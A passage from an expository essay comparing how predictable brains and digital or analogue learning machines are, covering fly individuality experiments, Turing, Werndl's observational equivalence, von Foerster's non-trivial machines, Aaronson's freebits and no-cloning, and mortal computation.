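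Fruit flies have small brains, which makes it easier to link differences in behaviour to differences in wiring. Leao and colleagues describe the clearest case, a group of neurons in the fly's visual system. Each neuron grows towards one of two target areas, and chance affects which one it reaches. Each fly had between 22 and 68 of these neurons, and between 6 and 23 of them reached the area called the medulla.

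Linneweber and colleagues found that flies whose medulla wiring differed more between the left and right sides walked in a straighter line towards an object. Each fly's performance stayed the same over time. When they bred from flies with extreme behaviour, the offspring again showed the whole range of behaviour, so hidden genetic differences were not the cause.

Breeding can't eliminate small differences in the environment. Mollá-Albaladejo and Sánchez-Alcañiz (2021), in *Behavior Individuality*, cite evidence that flies raised at 19 degrees form more synapses in the visual system than flies raised at 25 degrees. A slightly warmer spot in a vial might therefore affect a fly's wiring, though probably far less than a six-degree difference would.

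Churgin, Lavrentovich and colleagues (2025), in *A neural correlate of individual odor preference in Drosophila*, studied a different preference by letting genetically identical flies choose between two unpleasant smells. They then measured how the flies' brains responded to smells. Receptor neurons in the antennae pass signals through synapses to a second group of neurons. The receptor neurons' responses did not predict a fly's preference, but the second group's responses explained about 20 per cent of the variation in preference among 69 flies.

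This pointed to the synapses between the two groups. In 53 flies, the density of a protein found at these synapses explained about 9 per cent of the variation in preference. In a simulated circuit of 3,062 neurons, random variation at these synapses reproduced the differences in brain responses, while random variation in other parts of the circuit did not.

The smells a fly encountered during the choice test might have changed its brain responses. To check this, Churgin and colleagues gave 27 other flies exactly the smells that earlier flies had chosen. They could not tell from the brain responses which smells each fly had received. This rules out the test as the cause, but not earlier differences in food, temperature or smells while the flies were growing up.

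The shares of 20 and 9 per cent leave most of the preference unexplained, partly because preference and brain activity are both hard to measure exactly. Churgin and colleagues estimate that perfect measurements of brain responses would explain 46 per cent of the preference, but the plausible range is 6 to 90 per cent.

Genes can still affect how much individuals differ. In a maze without cues, some flies usually turn left and others usually turn right. Mollá-Albaladejo and Sánchez-Alcañiz report that when two flies that strongly prefer turning right mate, their offspring turn right half the time on average. But some genetic lines consistently contain more flies with strong preferences than other lines do. So a breeder could predict how preferences will be distributed in the next generation, but not the preference of any one fly.

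### Whether learning adds individuality

Animals raised alike have different experiences as soon as they begin to act. In *Learning is a fundamental source of individuality*, Manna, Brea and colleagues (2026) tested whether learning from these experiences makes the animals less alike. They tested 64 flies at the same time from each of 90 genetic lines, 88 of them wild-type and two with mutations that impair memory or vision.

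Each fly walked freely in a small maze with three arms, one lit green and two lit blue. For half of the flies, the floor of the green arm gave a mild electric shock. The other half never received a shock. Over 20 minutes, flies that could receive shocks spent an average of 23.3 per cent of their time in the green arm, compared with 29.9 per cent for the others. Together, the flies made almost half a million choices between arms.

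Manna and colleagues rescaled each group's results to the same range and compared the shapes of the distributions, because comparing their spread would not have separated the effect of learning from differences the flies already had. They measured shape using entropy, as Freund and colleagues did for roaming. Results mostly followed a bell curve in flies without shocks, but often departed from it in flies that could learn, in ways that varied between genetic lines. Two batches of the same line, raised in separate vials, gave similar shapes.

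The arm a fly was in when the shocks began also mattered. A fly in the green arm was shocked at once, while a fly in a blue arm received its first shock only after choosing green. The effect of the starting arm persisted over many later choices in flies that could learn, but soon vanished in flies that received no shocks. It was strongest in flies that initially preferred green and ended up learning well.

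To compare the sources of individuality, the researchers built simulated flies and removed one source at a time:

| Simulated flies | Result |
|---|---|
| Individual differences, genetic differences and learning | Best match to the real flies |
| No learning | Slightly worse overall, and wrong about how behaviour changed over time |
| No genetic differences | Worse |
| No individual differences at the start | Failed to reproduce the variation among real flies |

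Learning therefore had a modest effect. Differences that existed before the test mattered much more, and for some genetic lines learning seemed to make no difference. Genes shaped the range of behaviour, but it was hard to identify a fly's genetic line from its behaviour alone. A program that tried to do this was right only 3.4 per cent of the time, compared with 1.1 per cent for guessing.

Some of the change in shape may have simpler causes. Flies that could receive shocks made an average of 63 choices, compared with 89 for those that could not, so their results would vary more from fly to fly. Good learners also bunch together at the low end of the scale, because time in the green arm cannot fall below zero. In the simulations, flies that reacted to shocks but could not learn did not reproduce the unusual shapes, which partly resolves these doubts.

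Flies may also differ in how strongly they feel a shock. Manna and colleagues found no correlation between a fly's reaction to shocks and its results, but they say a more complicated relationship is possible. Churgin and colleagues had given a second group of flies the same smells regardless of what those flies did. Manna and colleagues did not do this with shocks, because no two flies match closely enough for a fair comparison. It is also unknown whether the differences would last beyond 20 minutes.

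Manna and colleagues describe the flies as tested under identical conditions, but the flies' experiences differed from the first second. The experiment therefore shows that learning can enlarge small differences in experience and make them last longer, but not that learning would make animals with exactly the same brains and experiences behave differently from one another.

### Different circuits with the same rhythm

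Some features of brains vary very little, which may help explain why brains don't fail often despite so much variation elsewhere. Leao and colleagues give an example from genetically identical grasshoppers. The bodies of certain neurons could lie several hundred micrometres from their usual place, but their fibres still followed the same path to their targets to within about 20 micrometres. Genes also determined whether two cells formed a connection, but not how many synapses it had.

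A neural circuit can function the same way even when the properties of its cells differ widely. *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (Prinz, Bucher and Marder, 2004) examined the circuit that drives a rhythm in the stomachs of crabs and lobsters. The study simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model, with different synapse strengths and neuron properties. Many very different combinations produced almost the same rhythm, because a change in one property can offset a change in another.

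An average can describe such circuits poorly, because averaging two that work can give one that doesn't. Suppose a circuit produces the right rhythm exactly when two properties of its cells multiply to 6. Circuits with the values 1 and 6 or 6 and 1 both work, but a circuit with their average values, 3.5 and 3.5, fails because the product is 12.25. Similarly, averaging the weights of two trained networks separated by a loss barrier can give a network that performs poorly.

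Living circuits also regulate themselves. A neuroscientist who studies the crustacean circuit writes in The Transmitter that many sets of cell properties give "good enough" behaviour, so a circuit's properties can drift without loss of function. The animals cope with temperature changes of more than 20 degrees, though every animal's rhythm breaks down if the water gets warm enough. So a forecaster can predict a healthy crab's rhythm without knowing the details of its cells, but would probably need those details to predict the temperature at which the rhythm will fail.

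## Whether machines and brains are unpredictable in different ways

An engineer can return a neural network to an earlier state in seconds, but nobody can do this with a brain. Still, both can turn small differences into large ones, and people trying to predict either one often have to settle for probabilities. Some writers conclude that brains are unpredictable in a way that no computer can be, while others think the difference is only one of degree.

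### Turing's discrete-state machines

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) classed digital computers as discrete-state machines, which jump from one definite state to another. His example is a wheel that clicks round a third of a turn every second unless a lever holds it. A lamp lights when the wheel is in one of its three positions. If the lamp lights in position 3 and the wheel starts in position 1, anyone can work out that the lamp will be on after 2, 5 and 3,002 clicks.

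A small physical error doesn't spoil this forecast. If the wheel stops half a degree off, it is still in position 3, and the next click takes it to position 1. Digital circuits similarly treat a voltage slightly below the standard level as a 1 and pass on a clean 1. Turing contrasted this with the universe as a whole, where moving one electron by a billionth of a centimetre might determine whether an avalanche kills a man a year later. He thought the nervous system was also sensitive to small differences, because a small error in the information about the size of a nerve impulse may make a large difference to how a neuron responds.

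Turing also claimed that reasonably accurate knowledge of a real computer's state gives reasonably accurate knowledge of its state any number of steps later. This is true if accuracy refers to voltages, because small voltage errors don't change the bits. It is false if accuracy means knowing most of the bits, since a single different bit can lead to a very different later state. When Summers and Dinneen changed one bit of a network's starting weights, training amplified the difference. Forecasters do have the advantage that they can read a computer's state exactly.

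Turing did not expect this difference to help anyone tell a machine from a person. In his imitation game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with both and has to work out which is which. He compared the brain to a differential analyser, a calculating machine that works with continuously varying quantities. A digital computer can't predict exactly what value such a machine will give for π, but it can choose at random between plausible answers:

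| Answer | 3.12 | 3.13 | 3.14 | 3.15 | 3.16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.06 |

The computer then gives each possible answer with the same probability as the analyser, though their individual answers may differ, and the interrogator would find it very hard to tell the two machines apart.

Aaronson (2013), in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, argues that predicting one particular brain is harder than imitating some brain-like system. He therefore sees no contradiction between Turing's 1950 paper and a 1951 radio talk, which he quotes. In the talk, Turing acknowledged that the case for a computer that behaves like a brain assumes that calculation could in principle predict the brain, and that the physicist Arthur Eddington had argued that quantum mechanics rules this out.

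### Deterministic rules that look random

Turing also remarked that an observer can't normally tell whether a computer contains a random element, since it might be basing its choices on the digits of π. Werndl's *Are Deterministic Descriptions And Indeterministic Descriptions Observationally Equivalent?* (2009) examines when observation can't distinguish a deterministic system from a random process. She calls the two observationally equivalent if they allow the same observations and give every sequence of observations the same probability.

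One of her examples is the baker's map, which treats a square like dough. It stretches the square to twice its width and half its height, cuts it down the middle and puts the right half on top of the left. A point with coordinates x and y, both between 0 and 1, moves as follows:

(x, y) → (2x, y/2) if x is less than ½

(x, y) → (2x − 1, (y + 1)/2) otherwise

Suppose an observer sees only whether the point is in the left or the right half. If x begins 0.1101 in binary, the first digit after the binary point is 1, so x is in the right half. Each step removes the first digit and moves the others one place left, so the observer sees right, right, left, right. If the starting point is equally likely to be anywhere in the square, each binary digit is 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently of the others. The observations then have the same probabilities as tosses of a fair coin, although the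 rule involves no chance.

Observing x more precisely only postpones the uncertainty. An observer who can tell 1,024 columns apart learns the first ten binary digits of x, which is enough to predict whether each of the next nine observations will be left or right. The tenth is still equally likely to be either. Werndl proves that for a broad class of systems, including this one, any observation that distinguishes finitely many values leaves some uncertainty about what comes next.

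The result also covers systems that physicists study, such as a ball bouncing among rounded obstacles. *Determinism and Indeterminism as Model Artefacts* (2025) credits Ornstein and Weiss (1991) with showing rigorously that deterministic and random descriptions can differ radically in form and still agree to any finite resolution. *On the Observational Equivalence of Continuous-Time Deterministic and Indeterministic Descriptions* (Werndl, 2011) extends the equivalence to systems that change continuously. For some scientific models, the equivalence holds at every level of observation, so the observed probabilities alone can't show which description is right.

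Every random process also has a deterministic equivalent. One can be built from a state that contains the whole list of outcomes and a rule that reads them off one by one. Werndl calls this construction a cheat because it hides the answers in the starting state. In 2009, she did not know whether every random process has an equivalent that avoids it.

These theorems support the view that brains and computers differ only in degree, but not for an observer who can see the whole state, because the equivalence depends on observations that lump different states together. An engineer can read every bit of a training run, so the equivalence doesn't hold for them. Strictly speaking, the theorem about the baker's map doesn't apply to a computer, because its conditions exclude systems that eventually repeat themselves, as any system with finitely many states must. It also doesn't apply to a run that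 has settled at a minimum, because nothing uncertain is left to observe.

The theorems also don't show that determinism is just a matter of description. *Determinism and Indeterminism as Model Artefacts* reports that Werndl argued in 2013 that wider theory and indirect evidence can favour one model over another. Such evidence is easy to find for a computer, because its designers know how the circuits work.

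### Fixed rules that defeat an outside observer

The cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster used a simpler argument to show that fixed rules don't guarantee predictability. He called a machine trivial if the same input always produces the same output. A non-trivial machine also has an internal state, which affects the output and changes with the inputs:

output = F(input, state)

next state = G(input, state)

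Suppose a machine has two buttons and two lamps. At first, button 1 lights the red lamp and button 2 lights the green one, but after each press of button 2, the buttons swap lamps. Someone who presses button 1, then 2, then 1 again sees red, green, green. Button 1 produced two different results, although F and G stayed the same.

An observer who can't see the state has to infer the rules from the outputs. With n inputs, m outputs and k states, each of the n × k pairs of input and state can lead to any of m × k pairs of output and next state, so there are (mk)^(nk) possible rule tables.

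| Number of inputs, of outputs and of states | Possible rule tables |
|---|---|
| 2 of each | 256 |
| 4 of each | about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ |
| 10 of each | 10²⁰⁰ |

A program that tested a billion tables a second would need about 580 years for the middle row. But as few as 32 presses could provide enough information to identify the table, because each output of that machine provides up to 2 bits and picking one table among 1.8 × 10¹⁹ takes 64. The difficulty would then be the computation rather than a lack of evidence. If the observer doesn't know how many states the machine has, however, no number of presses is enough, because the machine might be counting and could respond the same way a million times before it changes.

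Turing had set a similar challenge in 1950. He wrote a small program for the computer at Manchester that answered any sixteen-figure number with another number, and he defied anyone to predict its replies to untried numbers by studying earlier ones. He also argued that a machine with fixed rules can still learn, because learning changes only rules of a less basic kind. In a neural network, gradient descent stays the same throughout training, while the weights change and correspond to von Foerster's internal state.

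Brains are surely non-trivial machines in this sense too, since what an animal does depends on its past. So the argument gives no reason to separate brains from computers. It also applies only to observers who can't look inside the machine. Anyone who could read Turing's program could predict its replies, so the comparison with brains depends on whether anyone could ever read a brain that way.

### Copying a brain

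Aaronson asks whether a machine using any technology consistent with the laws of physics could copy everything in a person's brain that affects behaviour without harming the person. If so, a forecaster who had the copy and knew what the person was going to see and hear could work out accurate odds for each of the person's choices.

Copying a program is easy. In his talk *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI*, Aaronson calls AI "rewindable and repeatable and reproducible". A user who dislikes a poem it wrote can go back to the same starting point and generate another, or a thousand more.

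For brains, the answer depends on whether they have what Aaronson calls a "clean digital abstraction layer". This would be a level of description, perhaps neurons and synapses, that includes everything relevant to memory and thought and behaves like a digital computation. Smaller-scale events would affect it only as noise with known probabilities. A copy of this layer would not reproduce the original's noise, so it might make different choices, but it would still give the correct probability of each choice. Retraining a network with new seeds similarly gives estimates of how likely different outcomes are.

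If the relevant information includes details small enough for quantum effects to matter, exact copying is impossible. A bit is either 0 or 1, but its quantum counterpart, the qubit, can be in a combination of the two, α|0⟩ + β|1⟩. Measuring the qubit gives 0 with probability α² and 1 with probability β² (taking α and β as real numbers), and destroys the combination.

Suppose a copying machine turns |0⟩ into |00⟩ and |1⟩ into |11⟩. The laws of quantum mechanics are linear, so the machine's effect on a combination is the combination of its effects. A perfect copy would have to be something else:

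what the machine produces: α|00⟩ + β|11⟩

two true copies: α²|00⟩ + αβ|01⟩ + αβ|10⟩ + β²|11⟩

The machine's two outputs match two true copies only if α or β is zero. If each outcome has a probability of one half, measurements of the machine's two outputs always agree, whereas measurements of two true copies would disagree half the time. This is the no-cloning theorem, which applies to unknown states because someone who knows how a qubit was prepared can prepare another the same way.

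The theorem matters for prediction only if a person's choices depend on unknown quantum states, and Aaronson acknowledges that nobody knows whether they do. The smallest scale that matters for thought may be many orders of magnitude larger than the scale at which copying becomes impossible. If so, brains are hard to copy only because we lack the technology, and they differ from machines in this respect only by degree.

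### Freebits

Aaronson also explores a stronger kind of unpredictability, which economists call Knightian uncertainty, where there is no agreed way to assign odds. An example is whether humans will make contact with an extraterrestrial civilisation within 500 years. Radioactive decay does not qualify, because physicists know the odds exactly even though nobody can tell when a particular atom will decay. Aaronson does not regard that kind of randomness as freedom.

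A freebit is a qubit whose most complete description still includes uncertainty that can't be expressed as probabilities. Its state would have to trace back to the beginning of the universe without passing through anything a forecaster could have measured. If the qubit came from a laser, for instance, a forecaster could have examined the laser beforehand and calculated the odds. Chaos in the brain could then amplify a freebit. A single photon might disturb a few molecules near an ion channel, the channel might open, and the neuron might fire when it otherwise wouldn't. If freebits influenced decisions, some decisions would be impossible to predict even in distribution.

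Several discoveries would refute this idea. Psychologists might learn to predict people as accurately as astronomers predict comets, or physicists might find a simple description of the universe's initial state. The amplification of quantum events into neural responses might be too slow. Aaronson thinks a delay of ten seconds would be acceptable but a year would not. The amplification might also have too many effects outside the brain, which a forecaster could measure instead. Physicists might also trace every quantum state that matters to a source that someone could have measured.

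The last test already looks hard to pass. Aaronson's best candidate is the microwave radiation left over from the early universe, but it dates from about 380,000 years after the Big Bang, so the freebits would have had to survive the hot period before that. Rock would also shield a person in a deep mine from the radiation, and going underground seems unlikely to take away a person's freedom. Aaronson concedes that this radiation can't be the whole explanation.

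The weather is chaotic too, yet nobody thinks it has free will. Aaronson answers this objection by arguing that a butterfly may change whether a storm occurs but hardly changes its probability, because the forecast already averages over many other small disturbances. In a brain, one neuron close to its firing threshold might change the odds of an important decision. This difference is plausible, but he gives no measurement of it, and circuits that average over many neurons would reduce it.

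In a harder objection, a program passes Turing's test and breaks ties between equally good answers by tracking a gerbil's movements in a box. If those movements contain freebits, the program seems to gain freedom from an animal that knows nothing about the conversation. Aaronson answers that an engineer could unplug the gerbil and leave the program intact, while a brain's noise may be impossible to separate from its thinking. His answer therefore depends on whether brains have a digital layer distinct from their noise. Aaronson is himself sceptical of freebits and claims only that known physics allows them. His point about copying doesn't depend on freebits, since a brain that can't be copied could still follow calculable odds.

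### Quantum effects in the brain

Other theories claim that the brain uses quantum states to compute. This would require coherence, which lets the parts of a quantum combination affect one another. Contact with the surroundings destroys coherence, a process called decoherence. In *The importance of quantum decoherence in brain processes* (2000), the physicist Max Tegmark estimated how quickly this would happen in several brain structures. *Decoherence, Quantum Zeno Effect, and the Efficacy of Mental Effort* gives his results as between 10⁻¹³ and 10⁻²⁰ seconds. A nerve impulse lasts at least ten billion times longer.

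Tegmark concluded that classical physics is enough to understand how brain and mind are connected. *Decoherence, Quantum Zeno Effect, and the Efficacy of Mental Effort* replies that its theory, in which mental effort influences the brain, assumes rapid decoherence and doesn't need lasting coherence. Tegmark's objection therefore doesn't apply to the theory, but this isn't evidence that the theory is correct. Supporters of a theory that places quantum computation in microtubules, the protein tubes that give cells their shape, had disputed Tegmark's calculation. *Quantum Models of Mind* finds a mistake about temperature in their criticism. In *Indispensable Role of Quantum Theory in the Brain Dynamics*, Kurita accepts that networks of neurons can't work as quantum computers, but argues that decoherence alone doesn't make a system classical.

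Decoherence doesn't settle whether chaos amplifies single quantum events. When a combination of quantum states decays, one outcome still occurs by chance, and a sensitive circuit could amplify its effects. Aaronson, who also rejects the idea that the brain is a quantum computer, quotes the neuroscientist Christof Koch as saying that nobody knows how much of the randomness in neurons comes from quantum events and how much from ordinary heat. London and colleagues' experiment makes rapid amplification plausible, but it started with a whole extra spike rather than a change in a single molecule.

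Quantum chance differs from the hidden order of the baker's map. Experiments with pairs of linked particles show that the results can't all have been fixed in advance, unless the particles influence each other faster than light or the choice of measurements is correlated with the particles' hidden properties. Deterministic versions of quantum mechanics exist, but the best-known one puts all the randomness in the universe's starting state and makes the same predictions as the standard theory, so, like Werndl's list of outcomes, it doesn't improve any forecast.

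The source of the noise makes little practical difference to a forecaster, because nobody can track every molecule in a living brain, whether its motion is quantum or classical. Computers contain quantum events too, but their circuits are built to withstand disturbances smaller than the gap between a 0 and a 1.

A programmer can also add physical randomness to a computer, for instance by using radioactive decays in place of a pseudo-random number generator. The starting state then no longer determines the result. But all the randomness enters at one known point, where a program can record it. If a training run uses a million 32-bit random numbers, the record takes up 4 megabytes, and anyone who has it can repeat the run exactly. Nobody can make such a record for a brain, because chance acts at every ion channel and synapse. Adding physical randomness therefore makes a digital learner only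 slightly more like a brain.

### Learning that belongs to one piece of hardware

Some machines lack the protection that digital circuits provide. In 2022, Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning, distinguished mortal from immortal computation. *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (2024) explains that a digital network's knowledge is immortal in his sense because its weights work on any suitable computer, even after the one that trained them fails. In a mortal computation, the learned values are useful only on the hardware where they were learned, so the knowledge is lost when that hardware fails.

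Analogue chips store weights as physical quantities, such as how easily current flows through a component, and no two components are exactly alike. Suppose a component should multiply its input by 2, but its output is always 0.8 times what its weight specifies. Training compensates by raising the weight to 2.5, because 0.8 × 2.5 = 2. If an engineer then copies that weight to a component whose output is always 1.1 times what its weight specifies, that component will multiply its input by 2.75 instead of 2.

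An engineer who measured both components could correct for this by setting the new weight to about 1.82. Mortality is therefore a weaker obstacle to copying than the no-cloning theorem. It makes copying laborious, perhaps hopelessly so with billions of components that drift over time, but not physically impossible. *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* defines a computation as immortal if a shared standard separates the software from the hardware. This standard is the set of instructions that every processor of a given type must carry out. Any computation without such a standard is mortal, so we can infer little from its mortality about how hard it would be to copy.

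Even digital training depends somewhat on the hardware, but the trained weights can be moved to another machine and will usually work almost identically there, whereas a brain's synapses can't be moved to another brain in this way.

Engineers are interested in analogue hardware partly because it might use less energy, and they need training methods that suit it. The usual method passes errors backwards through the network, which on an analogue chip would mean converting signals into digital numbers. *The Predictive Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2023) describes a method that learns from forward passes alone, which avoids this conversion. The method still relies on matrix multiplication and would need further changes to run fully on analogue chips.

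Other designs build chance into the network's units. In *Energy-Efficient Supervised Learning with a Binary Stochastic Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2025), each hidden unit either fires or stays silent, with a probability that depends on the weighted sum of its inputs:

probability of firing = 1/(1 + e^(−sum))

A sum of 0 gives a probability of one half, and a sum of 2 gives about 88 per cent. A single response is unreliable, but responses to many training examples together carry the information the network needs. The proposed hardware needs very few resources to make these random draws. The whole run could be repeated exactly if a pseudo-random generator supplied the draws and started from the same seed, but not if they came from unrecorded noise in the device, even though the learning rule would be the same.

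Neuromorphic chips have circuits that imitate neurons. Some are fully digital and can in principle repeat their behaviour bit for bit. Others are analogue and, like brains, cannot, even though people designed every part. Whether a system can repeat its behaviour therefore depends on whether it keeps its states far enough apart for someone to read and restore them exactly, not on whether it is a machine or a brain.

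An analogue chip is still easier to study than a brain in one way, because an engineer can write nearly the same starting weights to the same chip a thousand times and measure how often each outcome occurs. Biologists have to use different animals instead.

### Five comparisons

The table compares a digital training run with an analogue learning chip and a brain. The middle column assumes that noise in the chip affects what it learns.

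| | Digital training run | Analogue chip | Brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the start fix the result? | Yes, if it includes the seed and the order of the arithmetic | Not if the start means only the weights and inputs | Not if the start means only the wiring and inputs |
| Can anyone measure the start? | Yes, exactly | Only to limited precision | Only in small parts |
| Can anyone repeat the process? | Yes, bit for bit | Approximately | No, only study similar individuals |
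| Can anyone copy the system? | Yes, exactly | Approximately, with corrections for each chip | Not today, and perhaps never exactly |
| Can anyone predict the result without running the system? | Sometimes, but there is no known general method | Sometimes, often only as odds | Sometimes, often only as odds |

The answers in the top row depend on what counts as the start. A random seed looks like chance to someone who knows only the training recipe, as does heat in a brain to someone who knows only its wiring. If the start included the exact state of every molecule, classical physics would make the brain's future as fixed as a training run's, and only quantum events would leave any of it undetermined. No forecaster will ever have that much detail about a brain, but a network's complete starting state may fit on an ordinary disk.

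Measuring, repeating and copying are all possible for someone who can read a state exactly and write it back, which is why the digital column has the same answer in each row. The evidence for a difference between computers and brains is strongest here. Whether it is a difference in kind depends on the smallest scale that matters for thought, which is the missing fact in Aaronson's argument. If that scale is well above the quantum scale, better instruments could in principle bring the brain's answers closer to those in the digital column, at least for the odds of its choices.

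The difference nearly disappears in the bottom row. A forecaster can sometimes find a shortcut for either system, such as the sign of the starting value in the two-valley example or an animal's established habits. Aaronson argues that a perfect predictor of a person would be indistinguishable from a second copy of that person. This seems right for a predictor of everything the person might do, but forecasting one decision may require much less than a copy.

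Even where no shortcut exists, a digital learner is easier to predict than a brain, because a forecaster can run a copy of it ahead of the original. On a computer that works twice as fast and does the same arithmetic, the copy would finish a 30-day training run in 15 days. This works only if the forecaster can also give the copy the same inputs. For example, an exact copy of a chatbot can't show what the original will write tomorrow unless the forecaster knows what its users will ask.
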